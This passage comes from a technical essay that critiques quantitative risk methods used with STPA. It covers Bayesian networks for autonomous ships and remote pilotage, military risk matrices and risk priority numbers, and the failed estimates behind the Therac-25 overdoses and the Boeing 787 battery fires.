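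Because the standard rule can give strange results when experts disagree, the engineers used a variant that divides the contradictory part among the conflicting answers. Both versions treat agreement as extra evidence, so if two experts each give a score of 0.2, the combined score is about 0.06 under the standard rule and 0.10 under the variant. Counting agreement this way makes sense if the experts have independent evidence, but not if they both relied on the same textbook.

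The engineers then used a formula to convert the combined scores into failure probabilities. For example, the experts scored inadequate pilot training at 0.45, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.4, and the formula gave a probability of 3.07 in 10,000. The formula therefore largely determined the size of the probabilities, although the experts influenced the order of the causes.

| System | Nodes | From records or handbooks | From experts | Compared with actual accidents or failures |
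|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance of a crewless ship | 26 | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | No |
| Cooling of a crewless ship | 37 | Failure rates, including software | Effects of safety measures, together with operating data | No |
| Remote pilotage | 74 | 10 causes, and the links from hazards to accidents and losses | 23 causes | No |
| Hydrogen-electric propulsion | 52 causes, plus later nodes | Nothing | All 52 causes | No |

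### Rankings that repeat the inputs

The tank's table contains a judgement about how strongly each cause affects the operator. The three networks with numbers mostly avoid such judgements by using OR logic, in which any one cause is certain to produce the effect. In the cooling system, for example, the controller may wrongly close the cooler valves because its hardware fails (0.0748) or because of a software error (0.0452). The probability that it does so is

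1 − (1 − 0.0748) × (1 − 0.0452) ≈ 0.117

OR logic has an awkward consequence for rankings. If a cause always produces the hazard, Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(cause, given the hazard) = P(cause) ÷ P(hazard)

The divisor is the same for every cause, so dividing by it doesn't change their order of probability. With OR logic, the tank's other emergency would have a probability of 71 per cent after valve 2 stayed shut, and the false report 36 per cent. That reverses the earlier ranking, although the starting probabilities are the same.

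The results for the cooling system show the same effect. Chaal and colleagues set the risk level to "high" and looked for the scenarios and unsafe control actions whose probabilities changed most. Apart from rounding, all the probabilities rose by the same factor, about 2.9. Pump failure changed most among the scenarios because it started with the highest probability. The network also links pump failure directly to the hazard, although the system has three pumps and can run on another if one breaks.

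The ranking of safety measures is more informative, because one measure can act on several scenarios. The four most effective measures were an alarm, thorough software testing during design, repeated checks of the software in service, and a second set of controls for the crew on shore. Together they reduced the probability of the hazard from 0.33 to 0.18, while another set of four reduced it only to 0.31. These results depend partly on the structure that STPA provided. Chaal and colleagues also recommend monitoring the health of the sensors, but in their sensitivity analysis one such measure was in the group with the least effect.

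For remote pilotage, Basnet and colleagues raised and lowered each input by 10 per cent. The most influential was trouble with data on the ship's movements, which changed the probability of a delay by up to 3.7 per cent and the probability of a death by about 2 per cent. Language problems, the crew's lack of skills, the pilot's lack of skills and trouble with traffic data were the next most influential. These five causes also have the highest starting probabilities, although the fifth is tied with lack of trust.

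A change of 10 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Neighbouring levels on the experts' scale differ by a factor of two or five. If the experts had put ship data and language problems one level lower, at 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10, the crew's lack of skills would have topped the list, and the probability that a ship comes too close to another vessel or to the seabed would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.30.

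Basnet and colleagues also measured how closely the experts agreed and found a coefficient of 0.956, where 1 means that everyone ranked the causes identically. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on one expert's unusual views, but experts on the same project could share the same mistake.

In the aircraft network, the strength of some links also affects the order of the causes. If the propulsion system fails, the network gives a 41 per cent probability that the pilot was ill or incapacitated, 31 per cent that the pilot misread correct instruments and 19 per cent that the pilot lacked training. The engineers concluded that people are still the main cause of dangerous events. But that conclusion was largely determined by the network's starting probabilities, which made pilot illness about 10,000 times as likely as the engine control system misinterpreting a pilot's command.

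The engineers tested the network by checking, for example, that the probabilities of a cause and its effect rose together. A network can pass this test whatever its starting probabilities, so passing shows only that the arithmetic works as intended.

### Comparing remote pilotage with the records

Nobody could compare the remote pilotage network with remote pilotage itself, which was still under development, but the Finnish records allow a rough check. One of the recorded equipment failure rates is 9 in 100,000. Even if that rate came from a single failure, it implies more than 10,000 pilotages in the year.

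The network gives a remotely piloted ship a probability of 0.407 of coming too close to something, 0.221 of a collision or contact, and 0.014 of a death. Over 10,000 pilotages, that would mean more than 2,000 collisions or contacts and about 140 voyages with a death. In the records of conventional pilotage, the shares of close approaches that led to a collision, a grounding or a delay match 7, 1 and 2 cases out of 13, so the year they cover probably had about a dozen close approaches, or a small multiple of that. The network would predict about 4,000 in 10,000 pilotages.

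Remote pilotage may well be riskier than having a pilot on board, but hardly by that much. The OR logic is a more likely explanation, since the figure of 0.407 is the probability that at least one of the 33 causes occurs. One ship in ten could plausibly have some language problem, but it is not believable that every such problem leads to an unsafe command and brings the ship too close to something. The 23 causes whose probabilities experts estimated would give 0.404 without the recorded equipment failures.

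The network then applies the accident rate from the records. About half of the recorded close approaches, which were serious enough for someone to report, ended in a collision or contact. Basnet and colleagues treated the experts' answers and the recorded rates as the same kind of frequency, but the two describe events of very different severity.

But the network underestimates the probability of losing a ship. Basnet and colleagues point out that this probability is zero because the accident reports they used contained no such loss. For simplicity, they also set the probability of a hazard from unidentified causes to zero. They judge the overall uncertainty of the results to be medium and recommend replacing the experts' estimates with operating data when it becomes available.

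### Large tables and missing loops

OR logic is popular partly because full tables grow quickly. A node with two yes-or-no parents needs four rows, as in the tank example, but a node with 21 such parents needs more than two million. Tables grow even faster when the parents have more than two states. In the network for the crewless ship, the system's prediction of what an obstacle will do depends on eight other nodes, including the type of obstacle and the traffic density. Their states can combine in 8,748 ways, and the table needs probabilities for each combination.

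Basnet and colleagues reduced their tables from 4,197,444 entries to 354, mainly by using a noisy-OR gate. The analyst estimates how likely each cause is to produce the effect alone, and the gate combines the estimates as if the causes acted independently. For the tank, a false report alone keeps valve 2 shut with probability 0.70, and another emergency alone does so with probability 0.20. The gate therefore gives a probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 when both are present.

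The full table had 0.95, because a busy operator is also less likely to notice that the report is false. The shortcut leaves out this interaction, and interactions are much of what analysts use STPA to find. Basnet and colleagues cite earlier work in which noisy-OR gates changed the results by less than 3 per cent. The error could be larger in a system where causes strongly reinforce each other.

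Grouping the scenarios also loses information. In STPA, fatigue may cause the pilot to give no advice, wrong advice or late advice, and these are three different scenarios. In the network, fatigue is a single node that triggers all three unsafe control actions with certainty, so a tired pilot gives no advice, wrong advice and late advice on the same voyage. This has little effect on the overall probability that something goes wrong, but it makes the network a poor guide to which mistake to prevent.

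A more basic limit is that a Bayesian network cannot contain loops, whereas STPA starts from control loops. At the tank, the pressure affects what the operator sees, which affects whether the operator opens a valve, which affects the pressure. Arrows for these effects would form a loop. Chaal et al. and Basnet et al. used the control structure to find scenarios but left it out of their networks.

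An analyst can avoid this problem by giving each variable a separate node for each moment. The current pressure affects the operator's next action, which affects the pressure ten seconds later. To cover one minute, the tank's network would need six copies of every variable, with tables linking each copy to the next. Utne and colleagues describe a simpler approach, which keeps the network's structure fixed and updates it with new data at intervals. Such a network can register that the pressure has risen, but it does not represent how the operator's response will lower the pressure. They also suggest running the network alongside a simulation of the ship, which could supply the missing feedback.

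### Ranking and monitoring

The ship researchers mostly defend their networks as tools for setting priorities and giving early warnings. Chaal and colleagues want analysts to identify every risk and find possible remedies before ranking anything, because a cause that looks minor at first may affect several unsafe control actions. This order avoids the habit Leveson criticises most, dropping hazards early because they seem unlikely. Basnet and colleagues likewise say that a low probability is no reason to ignore an event.

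But Chaal and colleagues go beyond ranking and describe a calculation "to certify" that the cooling system operates at low risk. They set the risk level to "low", use the network to revise the probabilities of the causes, and treat the revised values as safe limits. For example, the probability of a hardware failure in the controller falls from 0.075 to 0.024. The revised value is the probability an engineer should assign to that failure after learning that the risk is low. It is not evidence that the risk is low, and it does not establish that keeping the probability below 0.024 would make the risk low.

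The case for monitoring is stronger, because a warning depends mainly on whether the risk has gone up. If the tank's operator must handle a second emergency, the network can alert a colleague even if 0.118 and 0.275 are both twice what they should be. Basnet and colleagues suggest a similar use for pilots, who often have to decide after a fault whether to continue, pause or abandon the pilotage. The network would still have to represent the fault's effect reasonably well, but OR logic makes almost any fault look like an emergency.

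*Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2022) also lets the ship act on the result. The controller updates the risk as conditions change, weighs it against operating costs, and chooses the ship's machinery, control mode and speed. In a case study, it kept the ship under safe control along a route in changing conditions. Such a test can show whether the ship behaves sensibly, but not whether its risk figures match the rate of accidents. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and Torben, 2023) combines a network derived from STPA with an electronic navigational chart, as part of a method for designing and verifying such control systems.

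A controller that trades risk against cost needs a reasonably accurate risk figure as well as a correct ranking. If the figure is a hundred times too high, the ship will slow down for negligible dangers, and if it is too low, the ship may sacrifice safety to save fuel. Designers can correct an error that affects all causes equally by changing the weight given to risk, but not one where the network exaggerates language problems and underestimates software flaws. Utne and colleagues call defining the balance between risk and cost a major challenge, and say that turning general limits on acceptable risk into limits a ship can use at sea is still an unsolved problem.

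## Ranking loss scenarios by severity and likelihood

An STPA usually produces more findings than engineers can deal with at once. Berger warns in *STPA Guide* (2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, that a detailed control structure can yield hundreds or thousands of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. STPA has no procedure for ranking them, so they all look equally important to the people who must turn them into requirements. A fault tree or a Bayesian network can rank them, but someone has to build it first. A risk matrix takes less work, because each scenario needs only a severity category and a likelihood category.

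### The US military's matrix

American defence projects take their risk matrix from the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could cause an injury that keeps someone off work or cost at least $100,000, and Negligible if it is less severe than that.

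Likelihood has five levels, from Frequent ("likely to occur often in the life of an item") to Improbable. Each combination has a rating:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

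A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment never justify this level. A representative of the future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a risk rated Serious or High.

To place a loss scenario in the matrix, an analyst traces it to its hazard and then to the worst loss, which gives the severity. All the scenarios for Leveson's tank end in an explosion that could kill, so they belong in the Catastrophic column and can be ranked only by likelihood. The Department of Defense prefers measured frequencies where they exist and otherwise accepts a judgement based on the verbal descriptions.

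It generally treats Improbable as less than one in a million. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, say that a committee chose the numerical limits. There were too few levels for each to cover a factor of ten, so Remote covered everything from one in a million to one in a thousand. The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions field, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'".

Suppose the tank has a working life of 40 years and one emergency every ten years, and each valve fails to open in 1 emergency in 1,000. If the software is sound and the valves fail independently, the lifetime probability of an explosion is about 4 in a million. If an engineer has a degree of belief of 0.1 that the software contains the false report, and the operator would always believe the report, the probability is about 4 in 10,000. The Remote level is wide enough to include both figures, so the tank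 is rated Serious in either case, although an explosion is a hundred times as likely in the second. The rating rises to High only when the engineer's degree of belief passes about 0.25, because the probability of an explosion then exceeds 1 in 1,000.

The labels also vary between organisations. In a 2026 supplement for one of its test centres, the U.S. Air Force combines the standard's Medium and Low ratings into a single Low rating. A catastrophic but improbable mishap, which is a Medium risk under the standard, is therefore a Low risk at the centre.

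### How a matrix puts risks in the wrong order

In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox published a mathematical critique of risk matrices. He measured the size of a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, and showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Even a matrix with four boxes can show the problem. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A risk above the cut on both scales is rated high, a risk above it on one scale is rated medium, and the rest are rated low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.51 is rated high, and the product of the two is 0.26. A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.95 is rated only medium, although its product is 0.47, nearly twice as large.

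The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's proof, which assumes that likelihood and severity are independent and that all values are equally common. Under those assumptions, the four-box matrix produces few serious errors. For a randomly chosen high risk and medium risk, the medium one is actually larger about 2 per cent of the time, and for a medium risk and a low risk, the low one is larger about 17 per cent of the time.

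The results are much worse if severe accidents are rarer than mild ones. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk low only if both numbers lie between 0.25 and 0.5, which gives a product of at least 0.125. A risk rated medium has one number above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, which gives a product of less than 0.125. Every risk rated low is therefore larger than every risk rated medium. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such cases, because someone who used it to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would be wrong every time and would do better by tossing a coin.

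It is plausible that more severe accidents tend to be less likely, because designers usually work hardest to prevent them, though real risks do not lie on a perfect line. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox writes that this negative correlation may be common in practice, and that a risk matrix can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together.

The military matrix has more boxes but can produce the same kind of error. An explosion that would cost $20 million and has a lifetime probability of 2 in a million is Catastrophic and Remote, so it is rated Serious, and its expected loss is $40. A fire that would cost $9 million and has a probability of 9 in 10,000 is Critical and Remote, so it is rated Medium, although its expected loss is $8,100. An organisation may reasonably give catastrophes extra weight, but to justify rating the explosion higher, it would have to weight each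 dollar of the explosion's loss more than 200 times as heavily as each dollar of the fire's.

A risk matrix can rank STPA scenarios in the wrong order when a team compares scenarios with different losses, as when it ranks a whole plant's scenarios together, from frequent small leaks to rare explosions. Scenarios with the same loss share a column of the matrix, where a more likely scenario never gets a lower rating. The matrix may give many of them the same rating, but it will not reverse their order if the likelihoods are right.

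### Multiplying scores

VTT's guide uses a Risk Priority Number (RPN), a product of scores from 1 to 5. The team first scores each unsafe control action:

RPN of the action = severity × available time to respond × strength of knowledge

A high score for time means that the loss would follow quickly, and a high score for knowledge means that the analysts know little about the action. The team can drop actions with low totals before writing any scenarios for them. It then scores the scenarios for the remaining actions:

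RPN of the scenario = RPN of the action × likelihood × strength of knowledge about the scenario

In *Utilization of risk priority number to systems-theoretic process analysis*, Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues (2020) tried this kind of ranking on a subsea gas compression system. They screened out 38 of 130 unsafe control actions and 258 of 976 loss scenarios, which they judged much less critical than the others, so that engineers could concentrate on the rest.

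Ranking saves less work than it appears to. Scoring every item in an analysis of that size with VTT's formulas would take 2,342 judgements. Berger noticed that screening shifts the work to choosing the scores rather than reducing it, and thinks the benefit comes later, when engineers use the ranking to shape the design.

The products are hard to interpret. The scores are ordinal, meaning they give only an order, so a likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Suppose each step on the severity and likelihood scales is a factor of ten. A scenario that scores 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood then has the same expected loss as one that scores 3 for both, because its severity is a hundred times as great and its likelihood a hundred times as small. But the products are 5 and 9. With scales like these, the team should add the scores instead, which gives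 both scenarios a 6.

Including knowledge causes a different difficulty. Suppose the action "the operator does not open valve 2 when the pressure is too high" has an RPN of 40, and two scenarios for it both have a likelihood of 2. The team has read the software and understands the false report well, so that scenario scores 1 for knowledge and its RPN is 80. Nobody has studied how operators cope with a second emergency, so that scenario scores 4 and its RPN is 320. It makes sense to pay attention to what the team does not understand, but the totals do not show that the first scenario needs a repair and the second needs a study. After the study, the second RPN could fall to 80 without any change to the tank.

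Dropping actions before anyone has written their scenarios resembles the early dismissal that Leveson blames for many accidents. VTT's method partly avoids her objection because it does not score likelihood at that stage. But the time available to respond may depend on a cause that nobody has found yet. For example, an operator who can see the pressure rising may have a minute to open valve 2, but may not act in that time if the software reports that valve 1 is open. Berger wants experts on the system closely involved in deciding which actions to drop.

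*Development of functional safety requirements for DP driven servicing of wind turbines* (Puisa, 2019) studies ships that hold their position by computer while crews service offshore turbines. It ranks each safety requirement by the number of hazardous scenarios it protects against, without using scores. This method needs no statistics or expert opinion, but splitting "the operator is distracted" into five kinds of distraction would make any requirement that deals with it look five times as valuable.

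### Hazards and available controls

Leveson's 2019 proposal keeps the military matrix but has analysts use it to rate hazards instead of single component failures, which they often rate now. A helicopter crew flying in poor visibility might cope with losing any one of the altitude, heading or airspeed readings, so each loss could get a low rating. Nobody would rate the loss of all three together, because there are too many combinations to check. A hazard such as "the aircraft is too close to the ground" covers the combinations, as well as cases in which nothing has failed.

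Rating hazards also makes severity easier to judge, because the analyst does not have to trace thousands of component failures to their possible consequences.

For likelihood, Leveson proposes using the strength of the controls that could deal with each cause. She suggests four ranks, with the strongest first:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause through design and high assurance.
2. Designers can reduce or control how often it occurs through the design of the system.
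3. The system or its operators can detect it when it occurs and limit its effects.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

Leveson's ranks resemble the order in which the Department of Defense tells engineers to consider safeguards: remove the hazard, change the design, add protective devices, add warnings, and, last, rely on signs, procedures and training. The Department advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. Leveson's innovation is to use such an order to estimate likelihood as well as to choose a safeguard.

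The same scheme applies to software. In one of her helicopter examples, the flight control computers change the pitch of the rotor blades for too long because they do not register that the blades have reached the right position. The computers could use the median of several position readings, and the crew could get a warning if the computers lose contact with a rotor actuator. An analyst can judge how strong these controls are without a failure rate for the software.

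Here are the four ranks for two of the tank's scenarios, with a possible control for each:

| Rank | The software falsely reports valve 1 as open | Another emergency occupies the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate | Report "open" only when a position sensor confirms it | None, since other emergencies will still happen |
| 2. Reduce | Not needed if the sensor works | Divide the plant between two operators, so that fewer emergencies coincide for either |
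| 3. Detect and limit | Sound an alarm if the pressure keeps rising after an "open" report | Alert a colleague if nobody responds to high pressure |
| 4. Train | Teach operators that the report shows only the command | Train operators to check the tank first |

The false report gets rank 1 and the busy operator gets rank 2, so the false report counts as less likely. That is reasonable for a tank still being designed, if the designers do fit the sensor, but badly misleading for a tank already in service without one, because the flaw is certain to be there. A team that put its least likely scenarios last would postpone the false report, which has the best available repair.

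Leveson intends the analyst to base the first ranks on potential controls, before there is a design to assess, and to revise the ranks as designers make decisions and test them. To decide what to do next, a team could compare the control already in place with the best one available. The false report would then rank near the top, because the tank has no control for it and a sensor could remove it.

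Analysts can also disagree about which rank to choose. Suppose the designers make valve 2 open automatically at high pressure. One analyst might choose rank 1, because the operator's attention no longer matters. Another might choose rank 3, because the operator is still busy and the system compensates for it.

### Choosing between spacecraft designs

Leveson's group had already used a more elaborate version for NASA, which wanted to compare the safety of possible designs for human space exploration. The designs all involved new technology and new missions, so records of past flights were little help.

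The group listed the hazards of each phase, such as launch and landing, and general hazards such as fire and loss of life support. It rated the worst loss from each hazard separately for people, the mission and equipment. It left out environmental damage because managers had decided that every mission must meet NASA's planetary protection rules, so environmental protection could no longer be traded against other goals.

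The group used mitigation potential instead of likelihood. Specialists, guided by safety experts, rated how costly and difficult each safeguard would be (low, medium or high) and how effective it could be (from 1 to 4). Because there were hundreds of designs, a computer combined these ratings with the severities, using weighted averages, to give each design an "Overall Residual Safety-Risk Metric".

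Potential controls suit this decision better than they suit a repair list, because NASA was choosing what to build. A design is a better starting point if engineers can remove its hazards cheaply than if they can only train astronauts to handle them. But the final metric is a weighted average, which has the same arithmetical problem as an RPN. It assumes that moving from 1 to 2 in effectiveness is worth as much as moving from 3 to 4. Different weights could also change which design ranks first.

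For another NASA project, on air traffic control, the group instead assessed how much new automated tools might reduce an already high level of safety. It rated each tool on factors such as whether controllers would lose awareness of the traffic or the skills they need to take over from the automation. Most ratings were high, medium or low, and the group again converted them into numbers and weighted them.

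### A thesis on the military matrix

Leveson also supervised the most detailed attempt to fit STPA into the military matrix. Gregorian and Yoo (2021) began *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* by interviewing 23 people who work on risk in and around the US Department of Defense. They heard that many teams assess risk only because they have to, and that some presenters prepare whatever briefing will "make the boss happy". Different organisations also use different matrices and definitions.

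Their solution replaces probability with a score for "mitigation effectiveness". A design change that makes the cause less common earns 3 points, detection with a response earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. The analyst adds the points, but counts each type only once, so two design changes still earn 3. To satisfy the military standard, every total corresponds to a level of likelihood:

| Total | Level of likelihood |
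|---|---|
| 0 | Frequent |
| 1 | Probable |
| 2–3 | Occasional |
| 4–5 | Remote |
| 6 | Improbable |

A cause that the safeguards remove completely counts as Eliminated. An expert rates how severe the loss would be with each safeguard alone, from 1 (Catastrophic) to 4 (Negligible). The analyst averages these ratings and rounds down.

Gregorian and Yoo tried the method on an imaginary military helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot on board. In one scenario, the pilot misunderstands the state of the flight controls and loses control of the aircraft. The safeguards are a system that warns of danger (2 points), an emergency system that acts if the pilot does not (2 points), and better training (1 point). The total is 3, which makes the likelihood Occasional. The severity ratings of 4, 3 and 2 average 3, which is Marginal. Together, the likelihood and severity make the risk Medium.

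They analysed 67 scenarios from one part of the control structure. They judged that the safeguards would eliminate 30, and another six scored the full 6 points, so more than half ended up as Improbable or Eliminated. These results are a best case because they assume the programme adopts every safeguard. They also grouped the scenarios into 39 broader hazards and found that they could eliminate 16. They prefer the grouped version for giving managers an overview, although it can hide details that engineers need for a repair.

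Some of the eliminations are doubtful. In one scenario, a wounded or ill pilot slumps onto the controls. The safeguards would monitor the pilot and let the aircraft fly itself or pass control to someone on the ground. This could save many aircraft, but pilots would still fall ill, and the monitoring or the automatic flight might not work. Gregorian and Yoo recommend repeating STPA after adding safeguards, because the additions can introduce new unsafe control actions.

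The full 6 points are also weak support for a probability below one in a million. Suppose a design change prevents 99 per cent of occurrences, detection catches 99 per cent of the rest, and training deals with 90 per cent of what remains. If these safeguards work independently, 1 occurrence in 100,000 gets through. The resulting probability is below one in a million only if the cause had a probability below 1 in 10 without them. The score includes neither that starting probability nor any measurement of how well the safeguards work.

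Averaging the severities can make an extra safeguard look harmful. Suppose an automatic extinguisher would reduce an engine fire from Catastrophic to Negligible. It scores 2 points, which makes the likelihood Occasional and the risk Low. The programme then adds crew training, which on its own would leave the fire Catastrophic. The total rises to 3 points and the likelihood stays Occasional, but the average of the two severities, 4 (Negligible) and 1 (Catastrophic), rounds down to 2 (Critical). Adding the training therefore raises the risk rating from Low to Serious.

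Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose equal steps between the scores for ease of use, and say that measuring how much better one type of safeguard is than another would need a separate thesis. They worry that people could manipulate the scores, so they want different people to judge the safeguards and the severity. They could not compare their results with those of a traditional assessment because the helicopter was imaginary.

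### Whether control strength is a likelihood

Both proposals replace likelihood with the strength of controls. Leveson heads hers "Define Likelihood as Strength of Potential Controls". Gregorian and Yoo would rather treat effectiveness as a separate measure, but they convert their totals into the military's levels of probability for organisations that will not give up probability.

But control strength determines only part of a scenario's likelihood, which also depends on how often the cause arises. Suppose another emergency occupies the operator in 1 tank emergency in 5, and a better division of work prevents 90 per cent of these cases. The problem then remains in 1 emergency in 50. Suppose also that the pressure monitor is badly calibrated in 1 emergency in 1,000, and that training, the only available control, lets operators notice half the time. Bad calibration then goes unnoticed in 1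 emergency in 2,000. The ranks put the calibration problem first because its control is weaker, although the busy operator remains a problem 40 times as often.

Engineers can compare controls for the same cause without knowing how often that cause occurs. Valve 1 will stick equally often whether they fit a position sensor or train operators to distrust the report, so they need to know only which control lets fewer cases through. Control strength is more useful for choosing a repair than for deciding which of two unrelated scenarios to repair first. It is also easier to check than a probability, since an inspector can see whether the tank has a position sensor.

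Leveson acknowledges that her method assumes stronger types of control make hazards less likely, but argues that this assumption is better than those behind old failure rates and invented probabilities. She may well be right, but neither her article nor the thesis tests the assumption against accidents. Gregorian and Yoo point out that civilian and government safety engineers widely accept the order of safeguards. This shows that the order is established practice, but it doesn't show how much difference each step makes.

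The Moerdijk explosion is a reason for caution, because these rankings would place training below the automatic system that trapped the gas. An engineer therefore has to examine what a control does in each situation as well as what type of control it is. Researchers could test the ranks by applying them to the scenarios of systems already in service and counting the incidents at each rank. They would also need to record how often the causes arose, because otherwise a rare cause could make a weak control look strong.

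## Estimates that misled engineers and regulators, and one that warned them

Leveson asks on her slide whether a bad number is worse than none. Accident reports give some evidence, because investigators sometimes compare the estimate engineers made beforehand with what happened.

An estimate of risk can mislead people in three ways, which Leveson's tank illustrates. The number may be wrong, as it would be if valve 1 failed ten times as often as the engineers thought. The estimate may omit a scenario, as the original fault tree omitted the false report. Or someone may misuse the number. For example, the owner might treat the total for hardware failures as the risk of the whole plant and ignore operators who complain about the display. Better data can correct a wrong number, but finding a missing scenario takes a better search for causes, and neither prevents misuse.

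### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat a patient with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times as strong at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose. The previous model had separate hardware to prevent this, but AECL left most of the protection on the Therac-25 to software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six known accidents involved massive overdoses, although only 11 machines had been installed.

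AECL had analysed the Therac-25 with a fault tree in 1983. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion, with no justification for either. AECL assumed that testing had reduced the number of programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. The two probabilities apparently covered only faulty hardware and random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

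The figures may have been about right for those causes. But at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the cause was an error in the program. An operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. This happened to two patients within three weeks, and both died of their injuries. The fault tree omitted this scenario, and its labels made the omission hard to see, because a reader would expect "Computer selects wrong mode" to include software errors.

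AECL produced another figure after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers suspected one of the switches that the computer used to locate the turntable, but could not reproduce the fault. They changed how the machine detected the turntable's position and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have multiplied the failure probability of a switch by those of other safeguards. They think the overdose probably came from a software error, which the change would not have corrected.

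That December, a woman treated at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff looked for a cause, even X-raying her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Leveson and Turner quote a later report by the hospital's physicist, who cited AECL's figure and wrote that, after such an improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The report is direct evidence that the figure misled hospital staff. A second patient received an overdose at the same hospital in January 1987.

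AECL also gave the hospital assurances without numbers. It answered a question about the burn with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused it, and said that there had apparently been no similar injuries. After the first accident at Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly told the staff that an overdose was impossible. The centre checked for an electrical fault, found none and put the machine back into service, and the second accident happened four days later. Even without a calculated hazard rate, the staff at Yakima would still have had AECL's assurance that the machine was not to blame.

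AECL's new safety analysis, finished in 1988, gave every software event the same failure rate, 1 in 10,000 hours. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. The history of the previous model supports the criticism. Its software contained the error behind the Tyler accidents, but its hardware protection stopped the beam. No single hourly rate describes the pattern at the University of Chicago, where the error blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students were using the machine, then disappeared for months.

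Even so, the new analysis made the Therac-25 safer. The fault trees showed which failures could cause harm alone and which had to combine. An outside consultant inspected the code and could not establish high confidence in the parts that controlled the beam's energy and spread it over the treatment area, so AECL added hardware safeguards for both. AECL did not need an accurate failure rate to justify them. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 hours, each software event would occur about once in five years on a machine running 2,000 hours a year. Even a rate a hundred times lower would justify a safeguard against a fatal overdose.

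### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found a lithium-ion battery on fire. Nine days later, a battery of the same type overheated on a 787 in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had expected a battery cell to vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

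Japan's transport safety board, the JTSB (2014), later counted three events in fewer than 250,000 flight hours, a rate still at least 120 times the estimate.

The estimate came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. That record can support a low failure rate in industrial use, but it does not show how the cells will behave in an aircraft. If, for illustration, each cell had run for two years, the total would be about 245 million hours without a failure, enough for 95 per cent confidence that an eight-cell battery in the same industrial use would fail less than once in 10 million hours.

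GS Yuasa judged that conditions would be similar in the two uses. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing them, and pointed out that only the aircraft's cells would change altitude. Boeing required the probability of smoke to be less than 1 in 10 million, so the estimate also left almost no room for error.

Boeing's assessment also left out what happened in Boston, where heat spread from one cell to the other seven. Engineers knew that a short circuit could make a cell overheat, but assumed that only that cell would vent and that there would be no fire. They relied mainly on a 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a battery. The test battery was an early version, and its case was not electrically grounded, though it would be on the aircraft. When Japanese investigators repeated the test, heat spread through the battery only when the ground wire was connected.

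Because of that assumption, Boeing's analysis treated overcharging as the only cause of a battery fire, and engineers designed the protection so that overcharging would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody estimated how often a short circuit would start a fire, and even an accurate estimate of how often cells vent would not have included that risk.

Reviewers at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted the assessment without noticing either problem. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers justify their assumptions and data when they assess new technology, and that they be more cautious when they cannot justify them. An engineer who followed this advice would still estimate failure rates but would rely on them less. Boeing's repair included a steel enclosure for the battery and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, which limit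 the damage from a fire however often one starts.

### Two military assessments

The official assessment of the upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, which Leveson's group compared with an STPA, gave a low likelihood to several losses besides that of displayed flight information. Leveson writes that some of these had played a part in earlier Black Hawk accidents. One was the loss of communication in 1994 between a Black Hawk crew, the controllers in a surveillance aircraft and the American fighter pilots who shot the helicopter down by mistake. The official assessment did not include that set of conditions.

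The accident shows that the assessment was missing a scenario, but not that the likelihood rating was wrong, because an event can be unlikely on any one flight and still happen once in the history of a large fleet. Testing the rating would require the number of flights and a definition of "low".

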